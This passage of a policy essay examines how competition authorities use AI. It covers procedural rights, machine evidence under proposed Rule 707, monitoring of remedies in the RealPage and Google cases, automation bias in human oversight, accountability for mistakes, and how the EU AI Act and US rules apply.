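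The same reasoning would probably apply if the Commission retrained a machine-learning model after the firm had replied. The firm could ask for the version used for the final decision and a chance to comment on any important change. If the authority used an LLM, a supplier's new version might also count as an important change. The firm would also want to rerun the model with its own assumptions, for example with 500 tonnes open to competition instead of 300. *Computational Antitrust* argues that procedures must stay fair even when only one party has sophisticated tools.

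EU institutions have to give reasons for their decisions. A model's score of 0.93 is not an adequate reason, because a firm can't tell from it which conduct was unlawful or what to dispute. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to the score, which wouldn't give the firm that information either, and an LLM's written reasons might not reflect how it reached its answer. The firm could ask the authority to identify the original evidence for each factual claim and the official who assessed it.

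Finally, a court has to be able to review the decision. EU judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. To review a model's decision, they might need the saved version of the model, the data and an independent expert who could run it. American courts may be less demanding. Coglianese and Lai note that US federal courts tend to defer to agencies on highly technical matters, and ordinarily don't review an agency's choice of whom to pursue. But the DOJ still has to prove its case in court, which limits how much this deference helps it.

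In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the leading American case on algorithms and fair procedure, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a criminal sentence even though the judge had seen a risk score whose formula was a trade secret. According to Coglianese and Lai, the court reasoned that the score had only assisted a human decision. They conclude that courts are less likely to overturn decisions in which algorithms supplement officials than those in which algorithms replace them. However, the case concerned sentencing, and a court might be stricter if a secret score had helped to prove guilt.

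### Why GDPR Article 22 does little for companies

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), so a road-building company can't invoke Article 22 against a fine, even if the decision was fully automated. Coglianese and Lai therefore overstate the GDPR's effect when they suggest that it would give businesses at least some right to an explanation and that Article 22 will limit fully automated enforcement by European authorities.

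A builder who trades as an individual could invoke Article 22, and so could a manager who faced a personal penalty. But the article covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and a law can authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. The Commission follows a separate regulation with a similar rule, which also protects only individuals.

The word "solely" is less of an obstacle than it once seemed. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A manager could make the same argument about a score that officials almost always followed. The manager's employer would have to rely on competition law's procedural rights instead.

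### Machine evidence in American courts

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify only if the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. If an economist told a jury that a neural network had flagged the road builders' bids, the judge would have to consider whether the network was reliable. But an investigator who knew nothing about statistics might press a button and report the score to the jury. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

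The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. The proposal was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

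The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes the comments in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem that needed a rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already facing the problem, especially in criminal cases. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

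In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft's explanatory note lists points for a judge to consider, and several would help the road builders' lawyers. The judge should ask whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it and whether the opponent can access it. These are good questions, given how badly Imhof and colleagues' network did on Ohio's school milk tenders.

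According to the note, judges should usually exclude evidence from an AI system if nobody can explain how it reached its result. A judge could still admit the evidence if an expert described the system's training and showed, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The judge would need to ask which error rate the expert means, because where bid rigging is rare, a screen can classify most tenders correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

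The revised draft is not in force. The committee decided not to publish it for comment and wanted technology experts to examine it first. In June 2026, the higher committee that must approve new rules sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

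LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* records that the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to rely on the existing rules.

Bellin proposes solving the problem by extending the rule against hearsay to statements by AI, with exceptions for evidence that courts should admit. The rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said outside court as proof that it is true. Furman's committee thought the present rule probably didn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But the lack of cross-examination could equally be a reason to exclude AI statements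 by default, as Bellin wants. Much would depend on the exceptions, since an authority that ran its screen every night might argue that the results were routine business records, which American courts often admit.

### Machine evidence in the EU

The EU has no close equivalent of Rule 702 for competition cases. Its courts admit most kinds of evidence and then judge how reliable it is, so a firm would normally argue that a model's results deserve little weight instead of trying to exclude them.

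The Court of Justice warned about opaque models in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned a directive that lets authorities check airline passenger data against "pre-determined criteria" for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The court held that this wording excluded self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human review. It added that if nobody could understand why a program had flagged a passenger, the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy, which companies also have. However, the ruling concerned the wording of one directive, so it doesn't prohibit machine learning in competition cases.

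The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, which governs its antitrust procedure and contains tools it says were "designed for paper-based investigations" (European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules*). A 2025 consultation drew responses from 73 companies, law firms and other interested parties (Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003*, 2026). The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, and member states would agree on the text from 2027 (MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026*, 2025). Even on that timetable, the current regulation would still apply at the end of 2026.

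CMS's *EU Competition Law Briefing* lists five areas for reform, including fully remote investigations, faster decisions and access to the file. None deals specifically with evidence produced by AI. But the Commission is considering wider use of confidentiality rings, in which a small group, usually outside lawyers and economists, can study confidential material but not pass it on to the firm. If the ring included a data scientist with a working copy of the screen, the road builders could have it tested without seeing the rivals' bids it was trained on.

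## Monitoring markets and firms after a decision

A firm that loses or settles a competition case may have to do more than pay a fine. A structural remedy changes ownership, so a company that sells 80% of a province's asphalt might have to sell a plant. A behavioural remedy sets rules for how the firm acts, perhaps by capping its price. Most of the work of a structural remedy ends once the plant is sold, but someone has to check for years that the firm is complying with a price cap.

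In the United States, many civil cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. A firm that breaks the order is in contempt of court and can be fined. In the EU, a firm that breaks commitments the Commission has made binding risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover. The order or commitments may also provide for a monitor (a "monitoring trustee" in the EU). The firm pays this independent expert, who reports to the authority.

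The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for breaking a commitment to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. A software update left the screen out from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. Anyone who installed the update on a new computer could have noticed that the screen was missing, but the Commission had largely relied on Microsoft's own reports.

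Authorities probably neglect this monitoring because new cases bring more attention and the officials who know an old file move on to other investigations. The firm also holds most of the data. Customers can complain, but only about what they can see. A tenant, for example, doesn't know what data a landlord's software used to set the rent.

To check whether the five road builders had gone back to rigging bids, the province would need independent cost estimates, a record of who had stopped bidding, and all the builders' later bids, including the losing ones.

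### Terms a program can check

May suggests that legal texts written for computers could make compliance easier to monitor. He adds that competition law may benefit less than other fields because it combines complex economic tests with detailed facts about each firm. Drafters of a remedy can avoid part of this problem by choosing terms that depend on a price, a date or a source of data.

| Term | What goes in | Alert | How it could be false |
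|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt may cost at most €85 a tonne | Invoices and delivery notes | An invoice charges €91 | €6 was for night delivery, which the cap excludes |
| A search engine must send rivals new data every day | Delivery times recorded by both sides | No file arrived on Tuesday | The rival's server was down |
| Pricing software may not use rivals' private data | Code, training records and live inputs | A rent from another landlord's building | One company owns both landlords |
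| Access must be fair and non-discriminatory | Contracts, prices, costs and service records | One builder pays €97 a tonne and another €90 | The first orders small loads, which cost more to deliver |

The last term needs judgement even with perfect data. Software could estimate that small loads cost €3 a tonne more to deliver, but someone would have to decide whether the remaining €4 of the price difference was discrimination or a fair discount for a long contract. The drafters could instead require prices to stay within 2% of one another after subtracting delivery costs. A program could check that, but the asphalt company could still favour one builder by delivering to the other late.

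The EU's rules for sharing Google's search data include some terms that rivals can check and others that they can't. The rules come under the Digital Markets Act, a law for very large platforms that works alongside competition law. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. A rival can easily see whether each day's records have arrived, but it can't check the price without knowing Google's costs. Companies that license the data from January 2027 must pass external audits. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complains that nobody outside Google will audit the cost figures Google reports.

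### What RealPage may no longer do

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The DOJ sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' private data, such as the rents in signed leases, and helped them align their prices. A federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

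The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for running RealPage's rent-recommendation software and for training its models. The software generally can't use private data from buildings with a different owner to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in effect. It may use other landlords' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. The models also can't identify price effects in any area smaller than a state.

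A narrow exception applies to buildings with little history. If the owner has no comparable building, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until the new building has two years of its own data.

Other terms restrict the software's features. If it caps how much a recommended rent can rise from one day to the next, it must cap falls at the same percentage. RealPage also can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

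A program could check the rule on live data by listing every input behind a recommendation and looking up who owns each building. If the rent for one building depended on a lease signed last week in another, the program would raise an alert. The alert would be false if the same company owned both buildings through different subsidiaries, so the program would need an up-to-date map of ownership.

The monitor could also test a copy of the software by changing only rival buildings' private rents, which shouldn't change the recommendation. If the test also changes their advertised rents, it may raise a false alarm, because the settlement lets the software use public information.

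This test would miss a model that had learned from forbidden data but no longer needed it as an input. RealPage therefore has to retrain its models on permitted data, and the monitor can ask for documents showing how it did so.

The DOJ chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval, but does not appear to have announced who it is. RealPage pays for the monitor. The monitor can interview staff, read company records, and inspect the software's code and plain-language descriptions of what the code does. The monitor reports to the DOJ every year for three years, and the DOJ can extend this term by up to 18 months. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only on grounds of malfeasance. The reports are largely confidential, so tenants and independent researchers probably won't be able to check them.

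RealPage's top lawyer must also certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the rules on data and features. If the DOJ accuses RealPage of a breach, it only has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred. American courts usually require stronger evidence for civil contempt.

RealPage could obey every term without rents falling, since landlords can still react to advertised rents. The settlement lets the DOJ seek further measures within five years if it decides the existing ones have not fully repaired the harm. Because access to RealPage's code would not show whether they have, the DOJ could compare rents in cities where many landlords use the software with rents in similar cities where few do.

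### The landlords' settlements

The DOJ has also reached settlements with landlords that used the software. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, got court approval for its settlement in March 2026 and separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. In June a judge approved a $7 million settlement between nine states and another landlord, LivCor (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

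The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains a settlement proposed in July with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. The company's own pricing software can't use other companies' private data or pool data from the different owners Willow Bridge works for. The DOJ may inspect the code, and Willow Bridge's compliance officer must carry out annual audits that include randomly chosen employees.

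Willow Bridge must accept a monitor only if the court finds that it has broken the settlement, or if it uses another company's pricing software without a certificate from the seller that the product follows the rules. This saves a firm that complies the cost of a monitor, but the seller has an interest in keeping its customer.

The two settlements also have different rules on training. RealPage may train a model on other landlords' data once the data are old enough, but Willow Bridge may not use an outside product whose pricing algorithm was trained on such data. A program that checked both firms against one rule would therefore make mistakes, even though both settlements came from the same lawsuit.

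Morrison Foerster reports that a court has let a group of states pursue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. The renters' case ended with settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

### Google's technical committee

After finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, a US court ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors. A five-member technical committee helps the DOJ and the states enforce the order. PYMNTS reports that the committee's members have expertise in fields such as software engineering and AI, can't have recently worked for Google or its rivals, and can see Google's source code under confidentiality rules.

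Setting up the committee has been slow, as the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows. The court appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, but they couldn't start until 30 March because the parties were negotiating the members' contracts. On 4 May, the parties still had no signed agreement on access to source code. The committee had asked in early April to interview a Google employee who knew about data security, but a month later Google had not named one.

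The judge had expected the set-up to take one of the order's six years. In May, the DOJ estimated that rivals would start receiving data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. The judge has since approved the committee's last two members, a Yale professor and a technology executive (Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*).

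Google and the enforcers are still arguing about the details. In June the judge said Google deserved more information about the technical committee (Chris May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*). In October Google told the court that the enforcers wanted measures that went beyond its order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

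Better software could help once data sharing begins, though it would not have prevented most of these delays. For example, the committee could enter 1,000 searches and check how many appear in the data that rivals receive. Some would be missing because privacy filters remove rare searches that might identify a person, so the committee would have to decide whether the filters removed more than privacy required. It also has to audit the rivals' data security.

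In a separate case over advertising technology, a court in Virginia ordered Google in September 2026 to integrate its products closely with those of its rivals (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google*). Google keeps its advertising technology business but must appoint an antitrust monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). Software could check whether rivals' advertisements load more slowly than Google's, but an expert would have to find out why.

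### Designing remedies with AI

An authority can also use AI to choose a remedy. Competition authorities in Mexico and the Netherlands have tested this. May says such tools can, for example, use more detailed data and simulate how a remedy would work in practice. He doesn't say which authority tested which use, and he reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that the tools predict well.

In the asphalt case, a simulation might use past sales to estimate how builders choose between suppliers. It would then recalculate prices as if one plant had a new owner. Suppose it predicts that the average price will fall from €100 to €92 a tonne. If the price is still €99 a year after the sale, the authority has a reason to look again. The company may be undermining the new owner, but the simulation may also have been wrong, or the cost of bitumen may have risen.

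There seems to be no documented example of a competition authority using AI to monitor compliance with a remedy. May mentions this as a possible use, but his examples are only about designing remedies. An authority that already tracks prices to find new cases could easily also watch a firm under a decree, and some may do so without publicising it.

Monitoring is in one way an easier place to use AI than detection, because a decree can require the firm to supply the data.

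### How much autonomy a monitor's software should have

The case for more autonomy is that many errors are easy to correct. If software wrongly flags an invoice, the asphalt company can settle the matter by sending the delivery note. A program that checked 30 terms every day would make 10,950 checks a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 11 false alarms, which one official could handle. At 1%, it would raise about 110, and the company might reasonably complain about answering two a week.

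The case for less autonomy is that constant surveillance of a firm can do harm even if the software never makes a mistake. A firm that knows software examines every price may avoid an unusual but lawful discount so that it doesn't have to explain it. The authority would also hold a live record of the firm's trade secrets, which would be valuable to a rival or a hacker.

Both arguments have force, but they concern different parts of the work. An authority could let software collect the agreed data, compare them with the decree and send the firm factual questions without an official's approval. An official should decide whether to accuse the firm of a breach, since a public accusation can do damage that a later correction won't undo. The decree should limit data collection to what is needed to check compliance with its terms, and set a date for collection to end. Checking a price cap, for example,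 requires invoices but not employees' private messages.

Eliot's levels are a poor guide to how much supervision a monitoring tool needs. A program that checks invoices against a cap does no legal reasoning, so it is at Level 1 even if it runs for years without supervision. An LLM that assesses whether access is "fair" is doing Level 3 work, and an official should read its assessment before anyone acts on it.

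A lack of alerts can also mislead. If RealPage changed the format of its records and the program could no longer read them, the program would raise no alerts and RealPage would appear to be complying perfectly. The program should therefore report how many records it expected, received and checked.

### When the firm's own AI reports

A firm may prefer to have its own AI check its compliance and write the report. The AI can examine every transaction without the data leaving the company, and it can catch a breach before it harms anyone. According to Morrison Foerster, a DOJ official has advised companies to know what data enter their pricing tools, where the outputs go and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. An AI system could keep a daily record of all three.

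However, the firm chooses the AI, its instructions and the data it receives. If the firm has wrongly classified a rival's data as public, an AI that relies on the same labels will repeat the mistake in every report. Self-reporting can fail for more than a year, as it did when Microsoft's browser choice screen was missing.

The monitor could test the firm's AI by secretly adding forbidden records to a test copy of the data. If the AI reported all 20 planted records, the monitor could be 95% confident that the AI catches at least 86% of violations of that kind. The test would provide little evidence about how well the AI catches violations the monitor had not thought of. The monitor would also need to draw some samples directly from the firm's systems, because an AI can't report on data that the firm keeps from it.

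## Human oversight, accountability and dependence on suppliers

When a competition authority uses AI, an official usually has to approve the result. For example, the head of a cartel unit signs the request for a dawn raid, and a case officer checks the draft charges. These approvals protect the five road builders only if the officials notice when the software is wrong. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Most experiments on this bias were done outside competition law, and their results vary with who does the checking and how.

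### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge people accused of various crimes. The volunteers also saw assessments attributed to an AI system, some of which were wrong. Wrong assessments made the volunteers less accurate, particularly when they saw them before making their own judgment.

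Officials may be more careful than volunteers. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a hypothetical decision and a prediction to help them make it. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. However, the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud, so the civil servants were probably more suspicious than usual. The comparison also can't show whether officials trust experts and algorithms too much if they trust both equally.

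In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on bail received an algorithm's risk score and recommendation in a random half of about 1,900 real cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, so the judge was a useful check on it.

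Training doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had each had 20 hours of training in AI. Half saw LLM advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and half saw advice without those errors. The doctors shown the errors scored 73% for diagnosis, while the others scored 85%. Cartel officials do different work, but they also have to notice when a fluent, plausible text doesn't fit the evidence.

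Warnings don't seem to help much either. The court in *State v. Loomis* allowed the secret risk score only if it came with written warnings about its limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested such warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. With stronger graphical warnings, payment for correct answers and feedback, participants followed the advice less, but mostly when the advice was closer to the truth.

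Rare mistakes are especially hard to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays for weapons. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a legal draft is a different task, but an official who has approved 99 sound drafts in a row may well read the hundredth less carefully. May's warning that better models could make staff less cautious is therefore plausible, though better models also make fewer mistakes.

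### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government technology, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He says people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they tend to follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. He argues that the policies also give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to correct them. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of those who chose the algorithm.

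Under Green's proposal, which doesn't call for removing the person, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead. Public review is poorly suited to competition enforcement, because publishing the details of a screen would help cartels evade it. A court, an audit office or another authority could examine those details in confidence.

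His demand for evidence is easier to meet, but few authorities seem to have tried. Spain's competition authority told the Stanford survey that algorithms are "only as effective as the workflows and human oversight surrounding them", according to Global Competition Review. The lesson is sensible, but it would be more useful with a figure for how many of BRAVA's wrong flags the analysts reject.

### Designs that make the check more real

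In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice did less harm when people judged the case first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes a similar result. Its 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants relied on wrong advice less than those who were shown advice immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an authority that adopts them should expect its staff to complain.

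Before seeing the software's score or draft, an official handling the request to inspect the road builders could read the bids and write two sentences on whether they justify a raid. Officials would not have time to do this for a million seized files, but they could form their own view of a small random sample and compare it with the software's.

An authority can also mix test cases with known answers into the drafts under review. Suppose the head of unit receives 200 drafts a year and the authority secretly adds 20 with serious planted mistakes. If the head of unit sends back 12 of those 20, an estimated 40% of real mistakes get through, though with so few tests the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The planted drafts also make mistakes less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback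 helped people when targets became rare again. Someone must remove the planted drafts before they reach a real case file.

The third method is to audit a random sample of approvals after the event. If a second official spends a day on each of 40 of the 200 signed drafts and finds no mistakes, the authority can be 95% confident that no more than 12 of the 200 are wrong. That may be too many if each draft leads to a raid. An audit can also lead the first official to take more care. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. Judging staff by how many drafts they clear gives them a reason to check less.

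According to *Computational Antitrust*, when Greece's email tool can't match an address to a company, investigators can enter what they know. Answering a specific question like this is easier than looking for an unspecified mistake in a finished document.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, a penalty of four times the benefits in question and deductions from their wages. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using.

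The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made without staff and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But 44% is a very high error rate for a process that involves people. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by the people it had accused.

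The road builders' procedural rights would protect them much better. Even if they didn't reply to the charges, the authority would still have to prove them. A competition authority also brings a few cases a year rather than thousands.

Competition enforcement is more exposed to undetected mistakes than MiDAS was, for two reasons. First, MiDAS repeated its mistake so often that lawyers and journalists could see the pattern, whereas a competition authority might make the same mistake three times in ten years, in three different industries, without anyone connecting the cases. Second, an innocent firm may settle. The European Commission takes 10% off the fine of a cartel member that admits its part and settles, and a small builder that can't afford years of litigation might accept even if it is innocent, in which case the evidence would never be challenged.

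Screening resembles MiDAS more than a full case does, because software assesses thousands of tenders and few people look at the results. Mistakes in screening rarely become public. If an authority wrongly suspects a firm and then drops the matter, it usually publishes nothing, and if its software misses a cartel, the authority doesn't know. May discusses false AI output as a serious risk for competition authorities, but his examples of actual harm come from court proceedings in general. Authorities could keep a shared, confidential register of mistakes, as airlines do.

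### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an officer approves the false summary that presented a builder's refusal as talk of a common price. The authority includes it in the charges and fines the builder. Several people and organisations contributed to the fine.

The case officer is the easiest person to blame because they signed a false summary. But if the officer had to approve 300 summaries in an eight-hour day, they had about a minute and a half for each. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The officer should answer for ignoring a clear warning or skipping a check they had time to do. In practice, the builder usually can't sue the officer. American prosecutors, for example, have absolute immunity for the decision to bring a case.

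The head of the authority decides which tool to use, how many staff check it and how fast they have to work. May accepts that senior decision-makers needn't understand every input to an investigation, but thinks problems may follow if staff take significant risks without safeguards. The head should therefore be judged on whether a competent officer could have caught the mistake in the time available, which is fairer than asking whether the head knew about the email.

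The supplier made the model, but software contracts commonly limit what a supplier has to pay when its product fails, and the builder has no contract with the supplier. A new EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only natural persons, so a company can't claim under it. The authority has more power over the supplier than the builder does, because before signing the contract it can demand test results, notice of changes and a right to inspect.

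The reviewing court can annul the fine but may not be able to repair the damage. After winning its case over the TNT takeover, UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2022 the General Court accepted that the Commission's breach of UPS's rights was sufficiently serious, but rejected the claim because UPS hadn't proved that the breach caused its loss. A builder would face the same difficulty if the authority had evidence besides the false summary.

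None of them can answer properly without records. The authority needs to keep the version of the model, the instructions, the files it read, its output and the name of the person who approved it. ComplexDiscovery expects that merging firms will have to preserve material from their models as well as ordinary documents. If an authority demands such records from firms, it should also keep them for its own use of AI.

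### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including some uses in law enforcement. The Act's definition of a law enforcement authority, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers public authorities competent to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences. Whether a competition authority counts as law enforcement therefore depends on whether it deals with crimes.

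The European Commission therefore appears to fall outside it. Regulation 1/2003 states that the Commission's competition fines are not criminal. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated an Italian competition fine as criminal, but it did so to decide what protection a firm deserved under the right to a fair trial. The AI Act's test depends on the kind of offence an authority is competent to pursue.

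Ireland's competition authority investigates cartels as crimes, so it should count as a law enforcement authority. In Germany, bid rigging is a crime, but public prosecutors pursue the individuals and the competition authority fines firms under administrative law. If the German authority used an AI tool in an administrative case, the output could later become evidence for a prosecutor.

*Recital 59*, part of the act's introductory text, leaves some doubt about whether the law-enforcement category covers competition authorities. It excludes tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities but doesn't mention competition authorities. The better reading is that a purely administrative competition authority never met the definition, while tax and customs authorities needed the exclusion because they often handle crimes as well. One could also argue, less convincingly, that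 the category covers anything the recital doesn't exclude.

Even for an authority that investigates crimes, most tools would fall outside the list of high-risk uses in *Annex III*. The law-enforcement part of the list is short. In its condensed version, *Annex I*, the civil liberties group Statewatch includes AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation and AI that assesses certain risks about people. The table applies the list to four tools.

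| Tool | Administrative case | Criminal cartel case |
|---|---|---|
| Screen that flags companies' bids | Not on the list | Probably not on the list |
| Software that ranks seized emails by relevance | Not on the list | Probably not, unless it also rates their reliability |
| LLM that judges whether a confession is credible | Not on the list | On the list |
| Program that predicts which managers will join a cartel | Not on the list | On the list, if the act permits it at all |

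The first and last rows differ in that only the last concerns human beings. The European Commission's guidance makes a similar distinction for ordinary policing. A system that identifies dangerous areas doesn't assess particular people, but a system meant to predict whether specific people will commit crimes in such an area is on the list. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have separate sections on uses limited to natural persons and on whether human involvement affects the classification, so the final version could change some of these answers.

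A separate part of the list covers AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and law or apply the law to a case. In Austria, a court imposes the fines at the competition authority's request, so the court's legal AI could be high-risk even if the authority's isn't.

### What the act would require, and when

The supplier of a high-risk tool must design it so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore its output or stop it. The authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

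The experiments suggest that awareness is the weakest of these requirements. The Pakistani doctors had been trained, and the Americans in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment had read the warnings. Authority and support are more promising, because an official who has the power to refuse a draft and two days to examine it can act on a doubt. When police use AI to identify a person remotely, the act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for AI that assesses evidence.

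These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A high-risk system that a public authority already uses by then has until 2 August 2030 to meet the oversight rules, unless someone significantly changes its design first. This gives the authority a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the system.

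Whatever the level of risk, every organisation that uses AI in its work must take measures to support its staff's understanding of the technology. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The regulation also confirms that the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by EU institutions, so the Commission's competition officials wouldn't answer to the Commission's own AI Office.

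### The American rules

In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 regulates federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, so a road-building company could in principle benefit from it. It applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, which avoids the problem Green described.

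An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it and provide human oversight. People affected should have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they were supposed to stop using systems that did not comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

Whether a tool counts as high-impact depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis". A prosecutor who charges the road builders will say that the emails were the basis for the decision, even if software chose which emails the prosecutor read. On that reading, almost no tool for detection or document review would be high-impact.

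The Justice Department has acknowledged using some AI in contexts that affect rights, but its January 2025 inventory predates the memorandum. The FTC has denied using any AI in such contexts. If the FTC is right, it doesn't have to follow the stricter practices for any of its tools, so it would be worth publishing why it believes the tools it uses in investigations don't affect rights.

### The authorities' own rules

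Schrepel and Ribera Martinez found in September 2026 that, without a dedicated legal regime, some authorities had begun to write their own rules on what staff may put into a model. These rules differ between authorities. An authority could reasonably allow published decisions in any approved tool and seized emails only in a system on its own servers. It could also keep the statements of firms that have confessed out of LLMs altogether, because firms would be less willing to confess if they thought their statements might leak.

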